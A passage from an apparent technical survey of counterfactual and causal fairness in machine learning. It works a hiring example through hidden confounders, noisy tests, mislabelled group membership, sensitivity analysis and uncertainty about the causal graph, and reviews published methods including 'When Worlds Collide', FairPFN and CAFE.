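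Noise in the counterfactuals did more damage in other tests. In a simulated task with ten possible outcomes, the disparity was 0.64 for ordinary sets and still 0.26 for the new ones. In predicting people's professions from their biographies, it fell only from 0.20 to 0.11. The law school result may also be optimistic, because its counterfactuals came from equations fitted to the same survey, and the experiment treated them as exact before adding noise.

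The fairness guarantee requires correct counterfactuals, but the coverage guarantee holds even if the estimated counterfactuals are wrong, because it requires only that the same rule apply to the people set aside and to new applicants. An employer could therefore confirm that 90% of the ranges contain the actual rating without learning whether the ranges are fair.

Coverage is also an average over everyone, so it can be much lower for a small group. If 110 of 1,210 people belong to the group, ranges that cover 92% of non-members and only 70% of members still cover 90% overall.

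## Bias from confounding, measurement error and wrong equations

More data does not remove the bias from an unmeasured confounder, a noisy test or an equation with the wrong form. How much this bias distorts an applicant's adjusted score depends on which causal paths the employer wants to remove. Some faults bias only the estimates of how the protected attribute's total effect divides among the paths, while others also bias the estimate of the total.

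A smaller version of the hiring model, without the experience rating L, makes the arithmetic easier to follow:

M = 50 − 4A + e_M

Y = 10 − 2A + 0.5M + e_Y

Membership lowers performance by 2 points directly and by 2 more through the test score, so the total effect is −4 points. Test scores have a variance of 100 within each group. The table shows what the regressions would estimate with unlimited data under each of five faults. The true coefficients are the same in every row.

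| Fault | A on M | M on Y | A on Y directly | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.5 | −2 | −4 |
| Hidden cause of M and Y | −4 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −4 |
| Noisy test | −4 | 0.4 | −2.4 | −4 |
| Both of these | −4 | 0.48 | −2.08 | −4 |
| Hidden cause of A and M | −5 | 0.5 | −2 | −4.5 |
| 10% of group labels wrong | −3.2 | 0.51 | −1.58 | −3.2 |

### A hidden cause of the test score and performance

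In this example, the hidden cause is again diligence, U, with a variance of 20. It affects the test score with weight 1 and performance with weight 0.5. The rest of the noise in M has a variance of 80, so the total noise variance is still 100.

A regression of Y on A and M finds the coefficient on M by comparing people within the same group. It divides the covariance of M and Y within groups by the variance of M. The causal effect of M contributes 0.5 × 100 to the covariance, and U contributes 0.5 × 20:

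(50 + 10) / 100 = 0.6

The coefficient on A is the part of the performance gap that M does not account for. Members average 4 points less than non-members on both M and Y, so the coefficient is −4 − 0.6 × (−4) = −1.6.

The two errors cancel in the total for any hidden cause of this kind. If the coefficient on M is too high by δ, the coefficient on A is t − aδ, and the total is

(t − aδ) + a(b + δ) = t + ab

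An employer who considers both routes unfair can therefore still adjust scores correctly. The fitted equation is Y = 5 − 1.6A + 0.6M. For a member with a test score of 48, the corrected score is 52, and the adjusted prediction is 5 + 0.6 × 52 = 36.2. The true equations give the same result. The member scored 2 points above the group average, and on average a fifth of that lead comes from U, which adds 0.2 points to performance, so the prediction is 10 + 0.5 × 52 + 0.2 = 36.2. Using the true coefficients with an average noise of zero would give only 36.0, because that calculation ignores what can be inferred about diligence from the test score.

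An employer who wants to remove only the supervisors' markdown gets 5 + 0.6 × 48 = 33.8 from the fitted equation, but the correct figure is 34.2, so every member's adjusted score is 0.4 points too low. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) notes a similar asymmetry in measuring how decision-makers treat different groups. One kind of hidden confounding leaves the total disparity unchanged but can distort the direct disparity.

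### A hidden cause of group membership

In the earlier example of the poor region, suppose that 60% of members and 35% of non-members were born there, and that being born there lowers a person's test score by 4 points. The region adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 point to the gap in test scores, so the estimate of *a* is −5 instead of −4. The performance regression is still correct, because the region affects performance only through the test score. The estimated total effect is −2 − 5 × 0.5 = −4.5 instead of −4, so the adjustment gives every member half a point too many.

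In the diligence example, the difference between the group averages was the true total effect of A, and the regression only divided it wrongly. Here the errors don't cancel in the total, because the difference between the averages also includes the effect of the region. In this linear model, the error in the total equals the difference between the groups in how common the hidden cause is (0.25) times that cause's total effect on performance (−2). If being born in the region also directly lowered performance by 1 point, the error would grow from 0.5 to 0.75 points.

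### A noisy test

Tests measure ability imperfectly. Suppose M in the equations is the applicant's real skill, and the file records M plus a random error with a variance of 25. The test's reliability within each group, the share of the variance that reflects real differences, is 100 / 125 = 0.8. The error is unrelated to performance, so it increases the variance of the recorded scores but not their covariance with Y. The coefficient on the recorded score falls to 50 / 125 = 0.4, and the coefficient on A becomes −4 + 0.4 × 4 = −2.4.

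The supervisors now look more biased than they are. Members with a recorded score of 48 have an average skill of 47.6, because part of their lead over the members' average of 46 is luck. Non-members with the same recorded score have an average skill of 48.4, because part of their shortfall from the non-members' average of 50 is bad luck. The regression treats the two groups as equally skilled, so the difference of 0.8 skill points adds 0.4 to the apparent markdown. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024) reports the same pattern for two-valued mediators, where errors unrelated to the other variables lead to overestimates of the direct effect and underestimates of the indirect effect.

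Errors that depend on group membership can have the opposite effect. If the test understated every member's skill by 1 point but was otherwise exact, the gap in recorded scores would be 5 points and the estimated direct effect would be −1.5, which would understate the supervisors' bias.

An employer who knows the reliability can divide the coefficient by it (0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5) and recompute the direct effect. Testing the same people twice is one way to estimate reliability. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) deals with error in a continuous exposure, which affects both the mediator and outcome equations. Its method estimates the error variance while fitting one equation and uses that estimate to correct the other.

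The correction is appropriate only if performance depends on the skill. If the employer gives better training to people with high recorded scores, the recorded score itself affects performance, and its random part is no longer measurement error.

When diligence and test noise are both present, the covariance is 60 and the variance is 125, so the coefficient on M is 0.48 and the direct effect is −2.08. This estimate is nearly right because the two errors happen to offset each other. Correcting only for test noise would move it back to −1.6.

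### Errors in recorded group membership

If the two groups are equally large and 10% of the labels in each are wrong, then 90% of people recorded as members are actually members, as are 10% of those recorded as non-members. The recorded groups therefore differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the true effect, so the estimated effect on M shrinks from −4 to −3.2. The total effect on performance shrinks by the same proportion.

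Correctly labelled members now gain 3.2 points instead of 4. If the employer labels applicants with the same accuracy, a tenth of the members gain nothing, and a tenth of the non-members gain 3.2 points even though they never suffered the loss.

Mislabeling biases the estimate much more when one group is small. In a file of 110 members and 1,100 non-members, mislabeling 10% of each group would record 11 members as non-members and 110 non-members as members. Only 99 of the 209 people recorded as members would really be members, and the estimated effect on M would be −1.85, less than half the size of the true effect.

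This matters because many organisations do not record race and have to guess it. A common method, BISG, estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) treats such guesses as misclassified measurements and explains why they can distort a regression even when most of them are right. It also describes earlier work showing that BISG-based estimates often understate disparities because the method's errors are correlated with outcomes. The calculation above assumes random errors, but members of a minority group who have majority surnames and live in majority neighbourhoods may differ from other members in schooling and income. An analyst cannot correct for that with the error rate alone.

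### A curve fitted with a straight line

Chiappa and Gillam's simulation, described earlier, showed what happens when an equation lacks a term that involves the protected attribute. Individual adjustments can also go wrong when the missing term has nothing to do with A. Suppose that extra test points matter less for people who already score highly:

Y = 10 − 2A + 0.5M − 0.01(M − 50)² + e_Y

A linear regression still matches the average gap between the groups, which is now 4.16 points, so it gives every member 4.16 points when both routes are unfair. But the true loss depends on where the member's score lies on the curve.

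| Member's test score | True loss | Linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.44 | 4.16 |
| 46 (average) | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 62 | 2.88 | 4.16 |

The linear adjustment gives the weakest members in the table 1.28 points too few and the strongest 1.28 points too many. An analyst who checked only whether the adjustment closed the average gap would miss this error. It is still easier to detect than a hidden cause, because a plot of the residuals against M would show the curve.

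### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Analysts can rarely rule out hidden causes, and the usual remedies do not help much with individual scores. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* points out that methods based on instrumental or proxy variables estimate population averages and cannot generate a particular person's counterfactual. A sensitivity analysis instead estimates how much the answer would change if a hidden cause of a given strength existed.

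The classic example comes from the debate over smoking. Cinelli, Kumor and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Structural Causal Models*, recount that the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed to genes as a possible common cause of smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and others calculated that, because smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. Experts considered that implausible.

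The employer can make a similar calculation. The covariance of M and Y within groups is 60 in the diligence example. If hidden causes contribute an amount c, the rest comes from the effect of M, so

b = (60 − c) / 100

t = −4 + 4b = −1.6 − 0.04c

| Assumed c | Effect of M on Y | Direct effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| 10 (the true value) | 0.5 | −2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2.4 |

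The data fit every row equally well. For the markdown to be zero, the hidden causes would have to raise test scores while substantially lowering performance. Someone who knows the job may be able to rule that out, even without knowing whether c is 5 or 15. The employer could then be confident that a markdown exists, but not about its size, which the employer must know to adjust the scores.

Cinelli and colleagues developed an algorithm that derives such formulas for linear models in general. It subtracts the assumed covariance from the observed one, as in (60 − c) above, and treats what remains as an ordinary identification problem. They tested it on every question of the form "can this coefficient be computed if those other parameters are known?" in small models. It solved all 320 solvable questions for three-variable models and 96% of the 578,858 for four-variable models. An existing algorithm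 that could use known coefficients, but not known covariances, solved 21% and 29% respectively.

The analyst can also choose which parameter to make an assumption about. An employer might not know how strongly diligence affects the test but know from a training experiment roughly how much an extra test point raises performance. The analyst can then fix b at that value and determine t without guessing c.

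### Testing a fair predictor against correlated noise

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to individual predictions. It compares two models with the same arrows. Model A is the analyst's guess, in which the noise terms are independent. Model B is treated as the true model, and its noise terms can be correlated across variables to represent hidden common causes. The largest correlation allowed, p_max, is the "confounding budget".

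Their main example is the law school survey, with race as the protected attribute and an arrow from college grades to the entrance test score. The procedure is:

1. Fit Model A, calculate each student's residuals, and train a predictor that uses only these residuals.
2. Choose a correlation between the two noise terms and fit Model B to the same data.
3. Use Model B to compute the grades and test score each student would have had as a member of the other racial group.
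4. Calculate residuals for this counterfactual record with Model A's equations, and enter them into the predictor.
5. Square the difference between the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records, and average over all students.

The result is called counterfactual unfairness (CFU). It is zero if Model A is right, because the actual and counterfactual records then have the same residuals. An analyst can plot CFU against the budget, or choose a level of CFU that would be unacceptable and ask experts whether the correlation needed to reach it is plausible.

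With two noise terms, the worst case within the budget occurs at p_max. With more than two, setting every correlation to p_max may be impossible. If one noise term has a correlation of p with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination by gradient ascent, adjusting all the correlations together in small steps that increase CFU.

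They used this search on the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. The task was to predict employees' overall health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. All three noise terms could be correlated.

In both data sets, CFU rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly level over a wide range, and rose again near the extreme. In the law school data, the level range ran from about 0.1 to 0.9, and negative correlations raised CFU less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misspecification caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second.

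At every budget, worst-case unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one using all the variables and one using all except race. But the curves are not directly comparable, because the paper measures the baselines' unfairness as the average squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's. This may understate the baselines' unfairness. In the small hiring model with 40% members, a predictor that uses both A and M would score 3.84 on that measure, but changing an applicant's group would move its prediction by 4 points, which is a CFU of 16.

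### Why the correlated noise should have cancelled

A more serious problem with the law school result is that CFU would be zero at every correlation in a linear model fitted without a penalty, for the same reason that the total effect was preserved in the diligence example.

The full hiring model has the same structure, with M in place of college grades and L in place of the entrance test. Suppose e_M has a standard deviation of 10 and e_L has a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the equation for L under Model A and under a Model B with a noise correlation of 0.6. The two models fit the data equally well.

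| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of e_M and e_L | 0 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of e_L | 2 | 2.5 |
| Effect of M on L (h) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Direct effect of A on L (d) | −1 | −1.6 |
| Total effect of A on L (d + ah) | −3 | −3 |

In both models, the effect of A on M is −4. A member with M = 48 and L = 44 therefore has the counterfactual scores M = 52 and L = 47 under either model, and the predictor gives the same result under both. The hidden cause changes how much of the three-point loss in L comes through each causal route, but not the total loss.

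Curved terms do not change this by themselves. In Model B, the noise in L equals Model A's noise plus a multiple of e_M. Since e_M is M minus a constant and minus a multiple of A, an equation for L with linear terms in A and M can account for the difference, even if it also contains curved terms or interactions. Neither part of the noise changes when A does, so the counterfactual records still agree. The same holds for the three equations in the staff survey if each contains all the terms of the earlier ones.

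A penalty on the coefficients does change the result. Kilbertus and colleagues penalised large coefficients to avoid overfitting, as is usual with polynomial terms. If a penalty shrank d by a tenth in both models and left the other coefficients unchanged, the total effect on L would be −2.9 in Model A and −2.84 in Model B, so the counterfactual records would no longer match. Because the paper's polynomials contain the linear terms, most of the unfairness in its curves probably comes from the penalty or from numerical error, and little from hidden common causes.

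The low curves are therefore less reassuring than they seem. The method varies only the correlations among the noise terms of the recorded features and leaves out hidden causes of race itself, which do not cancel. Its results also concern the total effect. If the employer accepted A → L as fair, Model B would reduce the adjustment from 4.6 to 4.42 points, because the route A → M → L → Y would carry less of the loss. Kilbertus and colleagues describe an extension to path-specific fairness that uses the residual of an unfair mediator and the recorded value of a fair one, but they report no experiments with it. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), adds that the method still assumes every arrow between recorded variables is right.

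### Bounds when the protected attribute is confounded

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) study the case that Kilbertus and colleagues left out, where the protected attribute may share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators and background variables. They do not assume additive noise.

A parameter Γ sets the strength of the confounding. It limits how far the distribution of the hidden cause within a group can differ from what it would be if someone assigned group membership from outside. When Γ is 1, there is no confounding. For larger values, Schröder and colleagues derive the highest and lowest direct, indirect and spurious effects consistent with the data. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping even the worst of these values below a chosen limit.

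The table compares three predictors on simulated data in which a hidden cause affects both the attribute and the outcome. It gives the average bounds over five runs at one level of confounding.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that ignores confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

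The ordinary constraint removed most of the indirect effect, and the worst-case constraint brought both effects close to zero. The worst-case constraint's advantage for the direct effect is uncertain because the ordinary method's bounds had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs.

The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effect of race in these data, so this similarity does not show that the worst-case model removed the right amount of that effect. The published comparison also omits the ordinary constraint, so it does not show how much of the difference between the models came from allowing for confounding.

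The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and no one can check this from the data. It also covers only average effects, so even with the right value of Γ, the employer could not tell how many of a particular member's lost points came from the region of birth.

Sensitivity analysis is more useful for yes-or-no questions than for adjusting scores, because any change in the estimated effect changes an adjusted score but may not change a yes-or-no answer. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, published in September 2026, tested one verdict of non-compliance against confounding strengths from 0 to 1.5. Even at the greatest strength, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 0.21, above the 0.05 limit for unfairness, so the verdict did not change.

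### When several faults occur together

Real data usually have more than one source of bias. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard fairness data sets for three problems: outcomes that only stand in for what the analyst wants to measure, records that cover only some people, and policies of the organisation itself that affect the outcome, such as a lender's interest rates. In one of the paper's examples of the first problem, a firm predicts performance reviews because it cannot measure employees' quality directly. Every data set had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three.

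In the hiring example, the adjustment removes a uniform markdown in such reviews but not other errors. If supervisors reward a polished way of speaking that is irrelevant to the job, and speaking that way also raises test scores, the coefficient on M will include the supervisors' preference.

Fawkes and colleagues compute the best and worst values a fairness measure could take, given limits on the size of each fault. They trained a predictor on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups. With up to 5% of the labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the upper bound on the violation reached its maximum possible value. This bound describes the worst case, not the likely error. Demographic parity, which does not depend on the outcome labels, was more robust. For some measures, two faults together widened the range by less than the sum of their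 separate effects.

The paper also considers the share of people whose decision would change if their group were different. When some people are missing from the data, the range of possible values for this share widens in proportion to the number missing. If nobody in the data would get a different decision but 5% of the population is missing, the share in the population could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. This calculation assumes the analyst knows the share among people in the data, which requires a correct causal model.

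Bounds can also look precise because of an assumption. Fawkes and colleagues show this with the COMPAS data, where the label records convictions and misses people who reoffended without being caught. They assumed that nobody was wrongly convicted. When they also assumed that, among reoffenders in the same group, being caught did not depend on their other characteristics, they could compute the false negative rate exactly, however many reoffenders were never caught. The second assumption is doubtful if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time to see which ones narrow the range.

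## Uncertainty about the causal graph

Every correction so far depends on knowing which way each arrow points. In the hiring example, M → L means that a good test score leads to better jobs. L → M is also plausible if applicants took the test recently, since their earlier jobs may have taught them some of what it measures. Even an unlimited number of files may not show which direction is correct, yet the direction chosen can change an applicant's adjusted score by more than three points.

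### Why data often cannot orient an arrow

Causal discovery algorithms try to learn a graph from data, mostly by looking for conditional independences. For example, if a variable C is connected to both B and D, the graphs B → C → D, B ← C ← D and B ← C → D all imply that B and D are unrelated among people with the same C. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and tests of independence cannot distinguish them. An analyst can recognise the graph B → C ← D, however, because it implies that B and D are unrelated in the whole population but become related among people with the same C.

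The part of the hiring graph that covers A, M and L has an arrow between every pair, so it implies no independences, and any ordering of the three variables fits the data equally well. Common sense rules out orderings in which a test score changes someone's group, which leaves one with M → L and one with L → M.

Stronger assumptions can sometimes determine which way an arrow points. If the equations are linear and the noise is not normal, regressing in the wrong direction leaves residuals that still depend on the predictor, even though least squares makes them uncorrelated with it. If the noise is normal, the residuals are independent of the predictor in both directions, so they can't be used to tell the directions apart. A date in the file showing when the work was done would be more useful than these statistical methods, because work done after the test cannot have affected the score.

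### Reversing the arrow between M and L

Suppose, as before, that e_M has a standard deviation of 10 and e_L a standard deviation of 2, and that both are normal. An analyst who believes L → M regresses L on A, and then M on A and L. With unlimited data, the result is

L = 45 − 3A + e′_L

M = −27.6 + 1.17A + 1.72L + e′_M

These equations generate exactly the same data as the original ones, but membership now appears to raise test scores directly by 1.17 points. As in the diligence example, this happens because, among people with equal experience, members rank higher within their own group than non-members do within theirs. Here that difference outweighs the four-point gap in average test scores.

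The reversed graph has the same performance equation but different paths from A to Y. The employer objects to A → Y and A → M but accepts A → L. In the reversed graph, most of the loss in test scores comes through A → L → M → Y, which begins with the arrow the employer accepts.

| | M → L | L → M |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of A on M | −4 | 1.17 |
| Direct effect of A on L | −1 | −3 |
| Unfair effect on performance | −4.6 | −1.4 |
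| Adjusted score of the applicant with 48 and 44 | 49.8 | 46.6 |
| Adjusted score if the whole effect of A is unfair | 50.1 | 50.1 |

A non-member with the same record gets 47.2, so the applicant is either 2.6 points ahead or 0.6 points behind. The employer might also reconsider which routes are fair, because a one-point loss is easier to accept as the result of a free choice of trade than a three-point loss is.

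The last row is the same for both graphs because A has no causes in either, so its total effect is the difference between the groups. Reversing the arrow only changes how that total divides among the routes.

Other mistakes in a graph can also affect the total. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the car a person buys. An analyst who reverses the last arrow will think that race does not affect the choice of car and use the car as a fair predictor of salary. If one group makes up only 10% of the data, the analyst may also miss the arrow from race to education, which makes education look fair too. The paper proposes a method that needs no graph, but it assumes that the outcome depends on its causes in the same way in every group. The supervisors'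 markdown would violate this assumption.

### Approximate fairness under several models

One response is to look for a predictor that is fair under several plausible models. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, explain why requiring exact fairness under all of them is too strict. A linear predictor in the hiring example has weights w_A, w_M and w_L. If membership lowered people's test scores by 4 points and their experience by 3 points, counterfactual fairness would require w_A = 4w_M + 3w_L. A second model might attribute half of each gap to the region of birth, which would require w_A = 2w_M + 1.5w_L. Both equations hold only if w_A is zero and the weights on M and L have opposite signs. A third model that split the gaps in other proportions would force all the weights to zero, so everybody would get the same prediction.

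They therefore allow a small difference ε between a person's predictions in the two worlds. If a model determines each counterfactual exactly, a predictor f satisfies (ε, 0)-approximate counterfactual fairness when

|f(x_a, a) − f(x_a′, a′)| ≤ ε

for every record and every other value a′, where x_a′ is the record the person would have had with A = a′. If a model gives only a distribution of counterfactuals, the difference must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given the person's actual record.

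Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times a penalty, which sums the differences beyond ε over all people and all models. The analyst tries a range of λ values and keeps the smallest that meets the condition. In the experiments, the condition had to hold for 95% of people under both models, so the other 5% could be treated less fairly.

The first test used the law school survey, with race as the protected attribute and the two models from "Counterfactual Fairness", one based on residuals and one on hidden knowledge. As ε shrank, prediction error rose steadily from the level of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant predictor. The two models differ in how they treat noise, not in the arrows between recorded variables, so this test provides little evidence about uncertainty in the graph.

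The second test was closer to that problem. It used the COMPAS data, court records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Both causal models included hidden traits for juvenile and adult criminality, but one had arrows that the other lacked. Even with a small δ, the fair classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of the unfair classifiers as ε grew. A linear classifier matched a neural network only at loose settings, such as ε = 0.13 and δ = 0.5. Setting δ = 0.5 gives a weak guarantee because it allows a defendant's prediction to change by more than ε in half of the possible counterfactuals.

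An analyst could instead give each model a probability and take the weighted average of the results. Russell and colleagues advise against this because the average may be quite unfair under a particular model. Suppose the employer is 90% sure of M → L. The average adjustment is then 4.3 points, which is 2.9 points too high if L → M is true. A regulator who wants to limit the worst-case error would not accept this adjustment.

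The method in *When Worlds Collide* needs the analyst to supply a finite list of candidate causal models. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still requires this list and does not explain where to get the candidates. The paper offers no guarantees if the true model is missing from the list.

### Using only variables that A cannot affect

An analyst can also learn as much of the graph as the data allow and avoid every variable that A might affect. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, start from a graph that leaves an edge undirected when the data and background knowledge cannot orient it. They then sort the variables into three types:

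- Definite descendants of A descend from it in every graph that fits.
- Definite non-descendants do not descend from it in any of them.
- Possible descendants descend from it in some and not in others.

Their strict method uses only definite non-descendants, so its predictions are counterfactually fair whichever of the graphs is true. A relaxed method also uses possible descendants. The table compares them on 100 simulated linear models with 10 variables and 20 arrows each. The equivalence class was derived from the true graph, so the comparison doesn't include errors from learning the class.

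| Inputs to the predictor | Typical error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.621 | 0.288 |
| All variables except A | 0.637 | 0.200 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 1.031 | 0.023 |
| True non-descendants | 1.065 | 0 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 1.137 | 0 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from excluding the descendants of A. An analyst who knew the true graph and followed the same rule would have an error of 1.065, and uncertainty about the graph adds only 0.072. With 40 variables, the error rose less, from 0.600 to 0.800, because A affected a smaller share of them.

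In a survey of 395 school students, with sex as the protected attribute, the error in predicting mathematics grades rose negligibly, from 3.49 to 3.51. The learned graph had only four descendants of sex: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. The reported unfairness fell from 0.76 to zero, but zero was the only possible result because the counterfactuals came from one of the graphs used to choose the variables.

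Zuo and colleagues also prove that if A has no causes, no variable is left as a merely possible descendant of A. Every edge at A must then point away from it. Suppose that A → V and that an undirected edge connects V to W, which has no edge to A. If W caused V, A and W would be two unconnected causes of V. That pattern is detectable in the data, so the edge would already have been directed. The edge must therefore be V → W, and the same argument applies to the rest of the path. The analyst can thus identify every descendant of A without knowing the whole graph.

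This result is correct but does not help the employer. M and L descend from A whichever way the arrow between M and L points, so the strict method has no variables left to use. The residual-only predictor described earlier also works without knowing the arrow's direction, and it keeps information about individuals, but it requires additive noise.

The guarantee of fairness also requires a correct equivalence class. When the graphs came from a discovery algorithm, the strict method's unfairness in the 10-variable models rose from zero to 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a predictor with all variables. In another set of simulations, background knowledge reduced the relaxed method's unfairness from 0.075, when the analyst knew the direction of 10% of the undirected edges, to 0.018, when the analyst knew 60%. All these results assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

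*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) presents a related approach that learns arrows between clusters of variables, which the data can determine more reliably than arrows between single variables. Its goal is interventional fairness, a requirement on averages. If M and L were in one cluster, the employer would not need to determine the direction of the arrow between them, but could no longer accept A → L while objecting to A → M.

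### Bootstrapping the graph

The two previous methods produce a predictor. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* instead measures how much the result of a fairness audit depends on the graph:

1. Draw bootstrap samples from the training data.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, under restrictions that the analyst chooses, such as "nothing causes sex".
3. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class.
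4. Fit a linear model to each graph, using the sample that produced it.
5. Compute every test person's counterfactual record under each model, enter it into the classifier under audit, and report how much the scores vary.

The method also measures how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The reported figure is the average entropy of all arrows that appear at least once, scaled so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 means every such arrow appears in half of the graphs.

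The synthetic experiment used 1,000 records, each with a binary attribute A and two other variables, X1 and X2. The classifiers used only X1 and X2. The table gives results for logistic regression, including the share of negative predictions that turn positive when A changes from 0 to 1.

| Restriction | Entropy | Variance of a person's score | Share that switch, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
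| None | 0.77 | 0.0126 | 0.21 (0 to 0.60) |
| A comes first | 0.37 | 0.0006 | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.67) |
| Stricter ordering | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.63) |
| No arrow A → X1 | 0.54 | 0.0001 | 0.00 (0 to 0.07) |
| No arrow A → X2 | 0.83 | 0.0115 | 0.18 (0 to 0.59) |

Without restrictions on the causal order, the standard deviation of a person's counterfactual score was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Placing A first reduced it to about 0.02. Further restrictions on the order barely changed it, for the same reason that reversing M → L leaves the total effect unchanged in the hiring example. The results of an audit of chosen routes could vary much more. The remaining spread in scores also includes sampling error, since each model is fitted to a different bootstrap sample.

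A false restriction can make a wrong answer look certain. In the fourth row, forbidding A → X1 produced an answer near zero with a narrow interval, but the right answer was about 58%, because A had no causes in the simulation. The interval measures only disagreement among the graphs that the restrictions allow.

The COMPAS experiment covered 6,150 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. None of the classifiers used race as an input. The analysts placed race, age and sex first in the causal graph and allowed no arrows among them. Under this restriction, among the white defendants whom logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black (interval 24.5% to 29.1%). Among the Black defendants it predicted would reoffend, 39.1% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

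For the Adult census data, the audit with no restrictions on the causal order suggested no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When sex, race, age and native country had to come first in the order, it found unfairness against women with high confidence. This audit used only 10 bootstrap samples, so its intervals are rough.

Adding knowledge did not always reduce entropy.

| Data | Whole graph, before and after | Protected attribute and its descendants, before and after |
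|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.59 → 0.26 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Adult | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.76 |

The paper's explanation for Adult is that the restrictions removed some unrealistic arrows that had low uncertainty and left plausible ones that had more. The paper also suggests that rising entropy means the data do not support a restriction. That seems too strong, since a person's occupation clearly has no effect on their sex. In both data sets, the intervals for the switch rates generally narrowed even where entropy rose. To judge how reliable a score is, an employer should therefore look at the spread of the scores rather than the entropy.

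The procedure assumes there are no hidden variables, which partly explains the narrow intervals. The earlier bounds for women in the COMPAS data, which allowed for hidden common causes, were about 0.4 wide.

### Training on simulated causal models

Amortised methods do most of their computation in advance. A developer trains a neural network on many simulated data sets whose causal models are known. The network can then process a new data set in one pass, without the developer having to draw a graph or fit equations.

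Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, generated about 1.5 million random causal models. From each they drew a data set in which A affected the other variables, then deleted the arrows out of A and generated the outcomes again. The network saw the original data and learned to predict the new, fair outcomes. If D is a data set, x a person's record, y_f the fair outcome and φ a causal model, the network approximates

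p(y_f | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_f | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

The method averages the predictions of all the simulated models, giving more weight to those that explain the data well and were common in the simulation. The choice of simulated models, p(φ), takes the place of the graph. In all of them, A and the outcome are binary, and A has no causes. The whole effect of A is also treated as unfair, so the employer could not use the method to keep A's effect on experience.

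The main test used 600 simulated data sets of six kinds. In 40% of them, no competing method offered a better combination of fairness and accuracy, although some were given the true causal quantities. The remaining effect of A on predicted probabilities sometimes reached 0.2 in either direction, mainly in data sets with fewer than 250 people. When the original effect was very large, the network sometimes overcorrected. When A had causes of its own, the network behaved like an ordinary classifier and stopped removing the effect. An employer could therefore get unfair predictions if applicants' group membership depended on their region of birth.

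On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of race on the predictions was below 0.01. The paper's main text reports that the largest change in any person's prediction was below 0.05 for the law school data and below 0.2 for Adult, but an appendix gives 0.75 for Adult. The network can make predictions without a causal graph, but checking their fairness requires one, so Robertson and colleagues had to assume a graph for each data set to measure these changes.

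*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output a distribution of counterfactuals for one person. The simulated models have additive, independent noise and no hidden variables, so each graph that fits the data gives the person one counterfactual. Any spread that remains with unlimited data arises because these graphs give different counterfactuals.

One test used three normal variables, a treatment T, a covariate X and an outcome Y, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Six linear models, one for each ordering of the variables, produce exactly these data. An analyst might ask what Y would have been for a person whose T was 1 if T had been −1.

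| Models | Change in Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three with Y before T | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two with T first | −1 | 1/3 |
| One with X, then T, then Y | −0.67 | 1/6 |

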